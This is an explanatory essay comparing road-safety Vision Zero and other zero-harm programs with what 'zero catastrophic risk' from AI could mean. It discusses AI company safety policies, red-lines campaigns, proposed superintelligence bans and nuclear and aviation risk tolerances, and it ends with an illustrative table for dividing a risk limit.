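# Zero-Harm Programs and the Aim of Zero Catastrophic Risk from AI

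## What zero-harm programs are and what "zero catastrophic risk" could mean

A zero-harm program is a safety policy with the declared aim that harm of a given kind should not happen. Road authorities run such programs against traffic deaths, and employers run them against injuries at work. Sweden has also adopted a zero aim for deaths in fires and another for suicide. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence face a similar decision about how to word their aims. Advanced AI systems might one day cause, or help someone to cause, catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of control over AI systems, or the breakdown of systems a society depends on. (Legal definitions set lower and more exact thresholds.) Developers and regulators have to say how much risk of such harm they will accept. "None" is the obvious first answer, but it is less clear what that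 would commit them to.

### Vision Zero and the zero accident vision

Vision Zero is Sweden's road safety policy. Eveby and Håkansson (2024), in *Vision Zero*, trace it to a group of experts at the Swedish Road Administration, who drew it up in 1995 under Claes Tingvall, the agency's director of road safety. Parliament adopted it by a large majority in 1997. Its long-term goal, which has no deadline, is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic.

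Earlier policy had treated crashes as the problem and drivers as the cause. Accident investigators attributed around 95 percent of crashes to road users' behavior, so the remedies were mostly training, rules and campaigns, and planners weighed any further safety measure against its cost and the travel time it would add. *This is Vision Zero*, a short statement from Trafikverket, the agency that now runs Sweden's national roads, says that accidents will go on happening and that the problem is the deaths and lifelong injuries some of them cause. An engineer who takes this view will replace traffic lights with a roundabout even though roundabouts tend to have more collisions, because those collisions happen at lower speeds.

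The policy also shifts ultimate responsibility from drivers to the people who design the system, meaning the authorities that plan and build roads and the companies that make vehicles. Drivers must still obey the law, but the designers know that some will be tired, drunk or careless, and it is their job to keep those drivers' mistakes from causing deaths. Trafikverket says everyone already takes for granted that nobody should die in aviation, shipping, rail or ordinary working life.

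Some employers had adopted similar goals earlier. Japan's industrial safety association began a zero-accident campaign in 1973, and an American construction research institute set a "zero injury" target in 1993. Australian employers and unions agreed on the phrase "zero harm" in 2002, and companies there now recruit zero harm managers. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, call the common idea "zero accident vision" and define it as the assumption that all accidents are preventable, combined with a commitment to prevent them. This is much broader than the Swedish road policy, which leaves out minor injuries.

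Who is responsible for the result varies by employer. Zwetsloot and colleagues want commitment from every leader and worker in an organization. A chief executive of Bechtel, the American construction company, blamed accidents primarily on someone's unsafe behavior. That is close to the view about drivers that Sweden had given up, although Bechtel also authorized every employee to stop work that looked unsafe. The meaning of "zero" is also unsettled. In *A Multi-Perspective Framework of Vision Zero*, Alanko and Ruotsala (2022) list nine things that people take Vision Zero to be, including a mindset, a strategy, a goal and a campaign, and warn that using the words loosely leads people to misunderstand one another.

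### Five kinds of goal on one city's roads

People can set five kinds of goal for the same harm, and distinguishing them clears up some of the confusion. London's road deaths are an example of such a harm.

A zero aim is a declared long-term aim that no harm of a given kind should occur, with no claim that this will happen by a certain date. The Swedish goal fits this definition. London's fits it less exactly because it has a deadline. The city aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from its roads by 2041, according to Transport for London's *Mayor unveils new joint road safety plan as part of Vision Zero* (2026). Without the deadline, this would be a zero aim. Transport for London's *London road deaths down again in 2025, but more work to do* (2026) gives a provisional count of 96 deaths for 2025. Under a zero aim, each of these deaths is a failure of the system for engineers to investigate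 and design out, and the same would be true if there had been only one.

Unlike a zero vision, a zero target is a performance figure for a set period, and someone is held accountable for missing it. London would be setting a zero target if it told its boroughs that the head of highways would lose a bonus over a single death on their streets next year. The Mayor of London has written of an ambition that nobody should die in or under a bus by 2030. This comes fairly close to a target, because the date is near and the city could hold a small number of operators to it. The first pitfall that Zwetsloot and colleagues list is treating the vision as a target and making people accountable for reaching it, perhaps with money attached.

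An interim target is a dated, numerical step towards a zero aim. Setting one doesn't require accepting the harm that would remain. Sweden has set several, and London aims to cut road deaths and serious injuries by 2030 to 70 percent below the 2010–14 average. Hackney Citizen's *TfL 'not on track' for zero road deaths by 2041* reports that this means a fall from 4,870 a year to 1,461. London Cycling Campaign's *Vision Zero Action Plan 2 launches* reports a further target of a 65 percent cut by 2035 from the 2022–24 level.

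A risk tolerance is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that will count as acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold, and regulators in aviation and nuclear power already use them. Suppose London, with roughly nine million residents, declared that it would accept a yearly chance of death on its roads of one in 100,000 per resident, or about 90 deaths a year. If the true risk were a little lower, the city would be within its limit, and the limit would not require it to spend more on road safety. If 90 deaths were instead an interim target, London would replace it with a lower one after reaching it, whereas a tolerance would stay the same.

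The last kind of goal, the capability threshold, comes from AI, where it means a level of ability at which a developer must add further safeguards. Roads have a near equivalent in speed limits that rise with the level of protection. As Eveby and Håkansson describe Swedish practice, cars should go no faster than 30 km/h wherever they can hit pedestrians or cyclists, and only roads with a barrier down the middle get a limit above 80 km/h, except for roads with little traffic. A London borough that followed the rule could use speed, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for risk instead of estimating the chance of a death on each street. If it wanted a faster street, it would first have to separate the people from the cars.

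### The safety policies of AI companies

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have adopted rules of this last kind. Many of them publish a safety policy that states which severe dangers the company watches for, how it tests its models for them, and what it will do before it trains or releases a more capable one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would count as intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company could define its thresholds by the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model.

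Most rules rely on capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, for instance, paired specific abilities with specific safety measures. The company tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If it has, the company must put the matching safeguards in place before going ahead, such as tighter security against theft of the model or stronger filters on its answers. Some rules use a cruder measure. The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10^25 operations of computation. That figure is available early and easy to check, but it is less directly related to the harm a model might do.

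When Koessler and colleagues reviewed the policies in mid-2024, they found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The closest was Google's 2018 pledge to proceed, where there was a material risk of harm, only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, which they called a very vague threshold. They also thought it unclear whether the capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. Companies have since revised their policies, Anthropic most notably in 2026, but this problem isn't specific to any one version, because a capability threshold sets the point at which a company must act without showing how much risk the company thinks will remain afterwards.

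### Three readings of "zero catastrophic risk"

When a developer or government declares an aim of zero catastrophic risk from AI, the aim could mean three different things: that no catastrophe ever happens, that the probability of one is zero, or that no probability of one is permissible.

The claim that no catastrophe ever happens is about events, and events can turn out well by luck. Heinz (2025), in *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning*, reported that Helsinki, with almost 690,000 people, had gone twelve months without a traffic death. People still drove there all year, and any of them could have killed someone. If a city averages three traffic deaths a year, each independent of the others, the chance of a year with none is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. That city would have a year without traffic deaths about once in twenty years, without becoming any safer.

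Luck matters even more when the event is rare. If AI carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year, ten years would pass without one about nine times in ten. An AI developer also can't set an interim target like London's, which is to cut road casualties by 70 percent, from 4,870 to 1,461, because the number of AI catastrophes on the scale defined above is already zero. Its interim targets would have to concern something else, such as the estimated likelihood of a catastrophe or the safeguards in place.

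No developer that keeps building powerful systems can achieve zero probability of catastrophe. Every route from the system to a catastrophe would have to be impossible, and Koessler and colleagues name several that are at least conceivable: attacks on critical infrastructure, help in acquiring biological weapons, and systems that escape human control. Testing can't rule these out, because it covers a finite number of situations. Even 3,000 trials without a failure, if they are independent and typical of later use, show only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, at 95 percent confidence. Safeguards and protections against theft can also fail. Koessler and colleagues say that companies accept some risk whenever they decide to train or release a model, and give the example of a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. Small risks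 like this add up. If each release added an independent chance of one in ten thousand, a hundred releases would add about 1 percent.

Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds beyond some baseline. A developer might argue that its model adds none because competitors' models already pose the same danger. This may be true in a given case, and it may well matter in deciding whether to release the model, but the model's own risk and the baseline risk can both still be above zero. A company can be sure of bringing the risk from its future systems to zero only if it stops building them, and that would not remove the risk from models it had already released or from other developers' models.

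The third reading, that no probability of catastrophe is permissible, concerns what people are willing to accept and is the closest of the three to Vision Zero. Under that policy, Sweden began in 1997 to treat continuing road deaths as a fault that designers had yet to correct. It kept its roads open, though it would have had to close them if safety came before everything else at once. Police forces take the same attitude to manslaughter, which they don't expect to abolish but for which they would never publish an acceptable number.

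One can read "zero catastrophic risk" more strictly, as a rule that nobody may do anything with any chance of leading to a catastrophe. If the rule applied to conduct today, it would forbid everything that a demand for zero probability forbids, and further AI development would have to stop. If it is only an aim, development can continue, and a skeptic can fairly ask what the aim rules out. A company could call every remaining risk unacceptable and change nothing. In road safety, the yearly death toll makes such inaction embarrassing. AI developers have no such toll, so something else must hold them to the aim if it is to affect what they do.

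### Three answers to examine

So a developer or regulator can sincerely aim for a world without AI catastrophes, and can treat any chance of one as unacceptable, but it can't truthfully say the chance is zero while AI development continues. There are three main answers to how it should word its aim.

A developer could follow the Swedish model and aim for zero, declaring that no catastrophe is acceptable, naming no tolerable level of risk, and treating any remaining risk as work still to do. It could instead state how likely a given harm can be before it becomes unacceptable, and hold back whenever the estimate is higher. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a think-tank report from CFG, argues for strict limits of this kind because advanced AI belongs with other high-risk technologies. A developer could also do both, keeping zero as the aim and setting a binding interim limit. Capability thresholds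 are compatible with all three approaches, which is part of their appeal to companies, because a developer can comply with every threshold in its policy without saying whether it considers the remaining risk tolerable.

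## The case for refusing to accept any catastrophe

The argument for a zero aim is fundamentally moral, and its best-known version concerns roads. Two years after Sweden adopted Vision Zero, Tingvall and Haworth (1999) wrote in *Vision Zero – An ethical approach to safety and mobility* that deaths and serious injuries in traffic can "never be ethically acceptable". They relayed two rules for the people who design roads and cars. Designers must never exchange life and health for other benefits to society, and after every death or serious injury they must take the steps necessary to avoid a similar one.

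Under these rules, planners start from what a human body can survive. Tingvall and Haworth put the highest safe speed at 50 km/h where cars can hit each other from the side and 70 km/h where they can collide head-on, assuming the cars are well designed and everyone wears a seat belt. A city that wants faster traffic through a junction has to rebuild it, and if it won't pay for that, it has to slow the cars down. This gives designers definite instructions without requiring anyone to name an acceptable number of deaths.

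Defenders of zero often add that any higher goal permits the deaths that remain. Emmit Nelson, who chaired the American construction industry's task force on zero accidents, illustrated this in 1996 with an imaginary company of 100 employees. Five had suffered injuries serious enough to keep them off work, so the owner set a goal of only two for the following year. Nelson said that on the first working day of January, all 100 employees would think the goal allowed them to get hurt, because nobody had used up the allowance yet.

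Nelson's argument has force against a permanent tolerance, but his example proves less than he wanted because the owner's figure of two could be an interim target. For catastrophes, a permanent tolerance can amount to permission for very great harm. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 800,000 deaths on average, and a developer that called this chance tolerable would be claiming a right to impose it on everyone.

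Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and transport safety policy*, a philosophical study of Norway's version of Vision Zero, doubted that a goal of zero adds much morally. Someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible and someone who wants to prevent all of them may act identically, since each can only do their best. That seems right about people who are doing their best, but the two goals differ when people have to decide whether to stop. Governments, for example, usually set employment goals after working out how much unemployment their other policies require, and they can be satisfied once they reach those goals. Under Vision Zero the goal comes first, and any compromise with cost or mobility counts as a temporary defect that someone still has to fix.

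### Responsibility and consent

Vision Zero shifted responsibility from drivers to designers, which broke with the law in most countries. That law required drivers to behave so as to avoid accidents, so after any accident at least one road user had by definition broken it, and the inquiry could end there. Tingvall and Haworth wrote that if road users break the rules, whether because they don't know them, don't accept them or can't follow them, the designers must take further steps.

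This division of responsibility fits AI well. A developer decides how capable a model will be, what it learns from, which safeguards it has and who can use it, while users can inspect almost none of this. Suppose a company's terms of service forbid anyone to seek help with a biological weapon, and someone does so anyway. Under the old view of road safety, that person is to blame. Under the Swedish view, the person is still guilty, but the company knew that some users would ignore its terms and should have built the model so that ignoring them wasn't enough to get help. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar argument to the Security Council in November 2026, saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account.

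The argument from consent is stronger for AI than for roads. Elvebakk compared driving to skiing and swimming, which kill people every year without much public demand for regulation, because those who take part have chosen the risk. The comparison is already doubtful for traffic, where most victims simply needed to get somewhere and had no safer system to travel in. It fails almost completely for an engineered pandemic, which would kill people who had never used an AI system. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, said in its press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." In the institute's poll of Americans, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially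 all mental tasks, until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. A poll by a campaigning organization in one country is a poor substitute for consent, but it is some evidence that people have not consented.

Two parts of the Swedish scheme transfer badly to AI. One is the assumption that designers know how to fix what they have designed. A road engineer can replace a deadly junction with a roundabout. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much worse position for AI developers: the training process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical values inside a model, and nobody can say with certainty why the model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. So developers may be responsible for a fault they don't know how to correct. Scher and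 colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard this as a reason not to build the most powerful systems yet.

The other is the rule about learning from each death. Sweden could improve its roads one crash at a time, but a catastrophe that ends human control over AI leaves nobody able to apply the lesson. The campaigner Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. To be responsible in the Swedish sense, AI developers have to fix the causes of failures before the failures happen.

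### Is an unreachable goal irrational?

The most common complaint about Vision Zero is that nobody will ever reach it. When the Swedish government consulted on the proposal, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby both called it unrealistic, given the money and administration it would take. Researchers later interviewed 20 local politicians responsible for road safety, most of whom thought the goal important but unrealistic. Some saw no point in an unachievable goal, while others thought it was still the only morally acceptable one.

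Critics argue that an authority acts irrationally when it adopts an impossible goal, because it has misunderstood what goals are for. People set goals to guide what they do, and standard management advice is that a goal should be attainable, since people who know they will fail have little reason to try.

Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*, answered that the critics demand too much. According to the theory of goal-setting that two of the three had developed earlier, a goal is rational if having it helps people achieve it. To do that, it should be precise, let people evaluate their progress, and motivate them. Whether a goal of zero does motivate people is a question for evidence. The goal doesn't have to be fully attainable. Political movements have fought for freedom and equality for centuries without expecting to achieve them completely, and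 it would be odd to tell them to pick something easier. Rosencrantz and colleagues instead require that a goal be approachable, meaning that people can increase the degree to which they achieve it.

Vision Zero passes this test because it sets a direction (fewer deaths) and an end point (no deaths), though no date. Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019. Whatever share of that fall the policy caused, the country moved towards its goal.

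People also misjudge what is attainable. In 1953, proposals for the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox were dismissed as unrealistic. The disease was still killing about two million people a year when a coordinated program began in 1967, and the last case occurred in 1978. Eradication was possible because the virus lives only in humans, so it could not survive once vaccinators had broken the last chain of infection. Campaigners against Guinea worm, a painful parasite, cut cases from 3.5 million in 1986 to about 30 a year by 2017, but the worm turned out to live in dogs and frogs too, and it may never disappear. The risk of an AI catastrophe looks more like Guinea worm as long as developers keep building powerful systems, because they can't close every route to a catastrophe.

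### Approaching zero when the count is already zero

The defense of Vision Zero as a goal that can be approached, even if it is never reached, depends on harm that comes in amounts. An AI catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, and the count is already zero, so nobody can bring it any closer. Taken literally, then, the goal of zero catastrophes can't be defended in this way.

The natural fix is to aim for a probability of catastrophe that approaches zero. If developers cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, they raise the chance of getting through fifty years safely from about 60 percent to about 95 percent. This aim also differs from a fixed yearly limit. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 9.5 percent over a century. If the risk instead started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total would never reach 2 percent. Someone who aims at zero has a reason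 to insist on the second path, even though its initial risk is ten times higher, whereas a yearly limit of 0.1 percent would permit only the first.

Unlike road deaths, the probability of a catastrophe can't be observed directly. A decade without a catastrophe is likely whether the yearly risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, so it gives very little evidence about which is true. Checking whether developers are getting closer to zero therefore requires some other way to measure the risk.

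A defender of zero could answer that only the direction of change in risk matters. A company that protects a dangerous model better against theft has presumably made theft less likely, and it can know this without knowing either figure. Tingvall and Haworth recommended a similar method for roads. An authority would rate each road on its roadsides, lane separation, intersections and protection for people outside cars, rather than wait for crashes to show where the dangerous spots are. An AI regulator could rate developers' safeguards in the same way.

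The road ratings are credible because engineers understand what happens in a crash. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that established methods of risk assessment assume engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, which is reasonable for a nuclear reactor but not for a large language model. Developers also tend to change several things at once. If a company releases a model that has better filters but is also much more skilled at biology, the filters lower the risk and the skill raises it, so the company has to estimate both effects to know whether it has moved closer to zero. A developer that refuses to name an acceptable probability of catastrophe therefore still has to estimate the actual probability.

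### Who takes this position on AI

Supporters of several campaigns now want governments to rule out certain AI risks. They use similar language but don't all mean the same thing by "zero."

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which the organizers define as prohibitions on uses or behaviors of AI that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list, but its examples include letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, deploying systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, and developing systems that can't be shut down immediately if people lose control of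 them.

This is the strict view that no probability is permissible, applied as a rule of conduct and only to the things on the list. The organizers don't suggest that the world would be free of catastrophic risk if everyone obeyed. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to arms control and humanitarian law, where treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines forbid some risks outright because they are considered unmanageable.

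The organizers' examples are less absolute than their definition. One would forbid systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so the same system might be allowed if a human authorized it. The organizers cite company safety policies and the promises made in Seoul in 2024 as evidence that red lines already exist, but a company can cross those lines once it has adequate safeguards.

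The deadline now looks out of reach. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, backed red lines in September 2026. But in late November Guterres was still calling for countries to agree on common baselines for advanced systems. The next day a UN committee voted on a much milder text, which would affirm the UN's role in hosting discussions of non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the text passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected.

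The most widely signed text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. Requiring public support directly addresses the complaint about consent. But the statement leaves open what "safely" means, so it is unclear whether scientific agreement that the chance of disaster was one in a million would be enough.

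Prominent signatories seem to disagree about whether the statement demands zero risk. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wrote that researchers must find out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Taken literally, that would mean a zero probability of harm. Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures. His reading leaves room for some risk, though somebody will have to decide later how much is acceptable. The text fits Russell's reading better, since it prohibits one kind of system for a limited time and leaves other AI development alone.

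Scher and colleagues worked out what such a prohibition would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, monitored those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restricted research into better algorithms that might make up for the lost compute. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until developers could build superintelligence without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues set the upper limit below the training compute of some existing models because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

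They argue for the halt on the grounds that a 10 percent chance of human extinction, a figure they take from surveys and expert statements, is unacceptable. They add that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The argument doesn't claim that every risk is impermissible, so someone with a fairly high tolerance for risk could accept it. It needs no exact limit because the estimated risk is far above any limit a regulator would plausibly set.

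American legislators have gone further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 2026) would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the ban as permanent, and the sponsors' summary gives no conditions for lifting it. For superintelligence, this amounts to the strict rule that no probability of catastrophe is permissible. Development of other advanced AI would be paused until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers also have a bill against superintelligence.

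### The benefits a ban would give up

Landmines and nerve gas have few uses that anyone would miss, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and opponents of a ban say that its supporters ignore the benefits that would be lost. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the Future of Life Institute's proposal futile and potentially dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that their own proposed agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up America's technological lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

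Supporters of the 2025 statement reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. They want developers to build controllable tools for particular problems in medicine, energy and education. This is persuasive where a narrow tool is enough, but less so if the largest gains come from general systems, some of which the prohibitions would cover. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower threshold than outperforming everyone at everything.

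Some of what a ban gave up might also be lives. If a more capable system would have found a treatment ten years sooner, the patients who died in the meantime are a cost of the delay. The rule that nobody may exchange life for other benefits doesn't settle such a case, because there are lives on both sides. (The road safety researcher Rune Elvik made a related objection to Vision Zero, about money that could save more people elsewhere.)

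The better reply is that the two losses differ in kind. A society that waits can still build the technology later, although it can't bring back those who died in the meantime. Extinction would take away the benefits along with everyone who might have enjoyed them. Scher and colleagues argue similarly, accepting the drawbacks of a halt because racing ahead would be even riskier. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, they are probably right, even if the halt lasts for decades. If it were one in a billion, far fewer people would agree to wait that long for a cure, and most of those who refused would not think they had acted immorally.

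## The case for stating how much risk is tolerable

Someone who would halt AI development for decades over a 10 percent chance of extinction, but not over a one-in-a-billion chance, has a limit somewhere between the two. Supporters of a risk tolerance want developers or regulators to state that limit before they know what a particular model can do, and then hold the model to it.

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have set limits on risk for decades. CFG found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies then have to prove that they are within the limit.

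### One in a billion per flight-hour

The strictest well-known limit comes from aviation. Under American rules, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely must be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes this to mean a chance of about one in a billion or less per hour of flight. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

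The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the one-in-a-billion figure to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that all such faults together should cause less than one severe accident in ten million flight-hours. Adding up every possible fault to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to one in a billion flight-hours.

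The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures rests on an accident rate and two round-number guesses. It has lasted partly because the FAA doesn't rely on it alone. The FAA allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely, and it counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. For some equipment, such as emergency lighting, evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a meaningful probability, so the FAA asks for particular design features or reliability tests instead.

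### Two limits and the duty between them

A single limit gives no reason to reduce risk further once it is met, as with London's imaginary tolerance. British nuclear regulation therefore uses two. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year to a member of the public (1 in 1,000 for workers) as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator may run the plant but has to keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

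The test for ALARP goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains that an operator weighs the money, time and trouble a further safety measure would take against the risk it would remove, and can leave the measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. Suppose a new valve costs £2 million and prevents harm worth £1 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to fit it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. ONR does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure.

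Unlike the ALARP duty, the two limits have no legal status, according to the draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Their purpose is to show inspectors where to concentrate. A plant whose risk is above the upper limit can stay open for a time if its operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and, where it intends to keep operating, has a plan to reduce the risk.

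ALARP would be harder to apply to AI. Nuclear inspectors can usually compare a plant with established good practice, though ONR accepts that this is only a starting point in novel circumstances. An AI developer would often have to argue from scratch about what is practicable. Koessler and colleagues also note complaints from other industries that the principle is vague and stifles innovation.

### Lower limits for larger disasters

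A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between people dying one at a time and all at once, so many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill a lot of people. ONR's upper limit for nuclear site accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year, and its lower limit is 1 in 10 million a year.

Other regulators use a curve that sets the highest permitted frequency of accidents for each number of deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten people, 1 in 10 million for a hundred deaths, and 1 in a billion for a thousand. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold. Regulators who choose a slope like this regard one accident with a thousand deaths as worse than a hundred accidents with ten deaths each.

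For AI, the slope of the curve matters more than its starting point. Extending the Dutch curve to eight billion deaths, far beyond its purpose, would permit a yearly chance of about 1 in 60,000 billion billion. A gentler curve with the same starting point, on which the permitted frequency fell only in proportion to the rise in deaths, would permit about 1 in 80 trillion, and no developer could demonstrate that a risk was within either limit.

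There is also no standard number to adopt. Regulators in many fields have settled on 1 in a million a year for the risk to an individual, perhaps because they copied one another. But for an accident that kills a thousand people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

A regulator could instead weigh AI's harms against its benefits, as regulators have done for shipping. They used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation delivers for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work well for AI, because much of its benefit, such as scientific discoveries, may never show up in a company's revenue.

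### Tolerance first, capability thresholds second

AI companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds without saying what level of risk they correspond to. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable and then set capability thresholds accordingly.

For biological weapons, for example, a company or regulator first decides how large an increase in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack it would accept. Its analysts then build a risk model, which sets out the steps from an AI system's abilities to the harm: someone has the idea, gets past the safeguards, makes the agent and releases it. They use the risk model to estimate how capable a system could become before the increase exceeded the limit, and that level of ability becomes the capability threshold. They also estimate which safeguards would bring the risk back within the limit. From then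 on the company mainly tests for the ability, which it can do far more reliably than it can estimate the chance of an attack.

Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for the tolerance to work as an automatic rule. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates more weight if they became more reliable.

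Advocates want a numerical risk tolerance partly because it concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability is only a proxy for harm. Companies that set capability thresholds seem to have focused on whether a capability could lead to disaster, much more than on how likely that was. This can make a threshold too lax or too strict. It can be too strict, for instance, when hardly anyone who would misuse the model can get access to it.

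A tolerance also lets a company compare unlike dangers. If it expresses the risks from biology and from hacking in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can see whether it is spending heavily on the smaller one. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would allow this comparison, without any limit. A regulator who sets a limit doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which might be out of date within a year, but somebody has to check each company's estimates.

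The best argument for stating a tolerable level of risk is that a company can do it before training a model. Once it has spent a fortune on training, it has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk it finds is acceptable. If it wrote down the limit beforehand, it can no longer move the limit to fit the result. It can still underestimate the risk, so a stated tolerance makes self-deception harder but still possible.

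### Paired measures of danger and safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could apply a risk tolerance day to day by turning it into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, measures danger. A key control indicator, such as the number of users a month who trick the model into helping with something forbidden, measures how well safeguards work. The developer sets in advance the level of protection required for each level of danger.

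Their example, which they label fictional, uses Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. If a model solves 60 percent of the exercises, the developer must meet the third level of a published security scale for protecting the model against theft. This is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year.

Any two of a developer's risk tolerance, the danger its model poses and the strength of its safeguards determine the third. A developer with a fixed tolerance and a very capable model can calculate how good its safeguards must be. If its safeguards are already as good as it can make them, it can calculate how capable a model it can build without exceeding its tolerance. Campos and colleagues think the second case is the usual one for the gravest risks, because developers have few safeguards against them. When the safeguards fall short, development has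 to stop until they are adequate.

Applying a limit on tolerable risk depends on knowing how much real-world risk a test score represents. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts, over several rounds, which tasks a model would have to be able to do before a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then make up the test. They say that above a certain level of ability, such tests are no longer enough, and a developer needs positive evidence that a model capable of causing a disaster won't do so. When they wrote, no method gave strong assurance of this for large language models.

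### Dividing a limit: an illustration

The figures in this example are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose a regulator decides that the chance of an AI catastrophe, from all developers together, must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. There are five developers, and the regulator gives each an equal share, or 1 in 50,000. Each developer divides its share equally among three routes to catastrophe: an engineered pandemic, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a system that escapes human control. That leaves 1 in 150,000 a year for each route.

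The developer next estimates how likely each catastrophe would be without safeguards. It then divides the permitted risk by this estimate to get the share of would-be catastrophes that its safeguards may let through.

| Route | Yearly chance without safeguards | Permitted yearly chance | Safeguards may fail at most | Tests without a failure needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 time in 150 | 450 |
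| Attack on infrastructure | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 time in 50 | 150 |
| Loss of control | 1 in 500 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 time in 300 | 900 |

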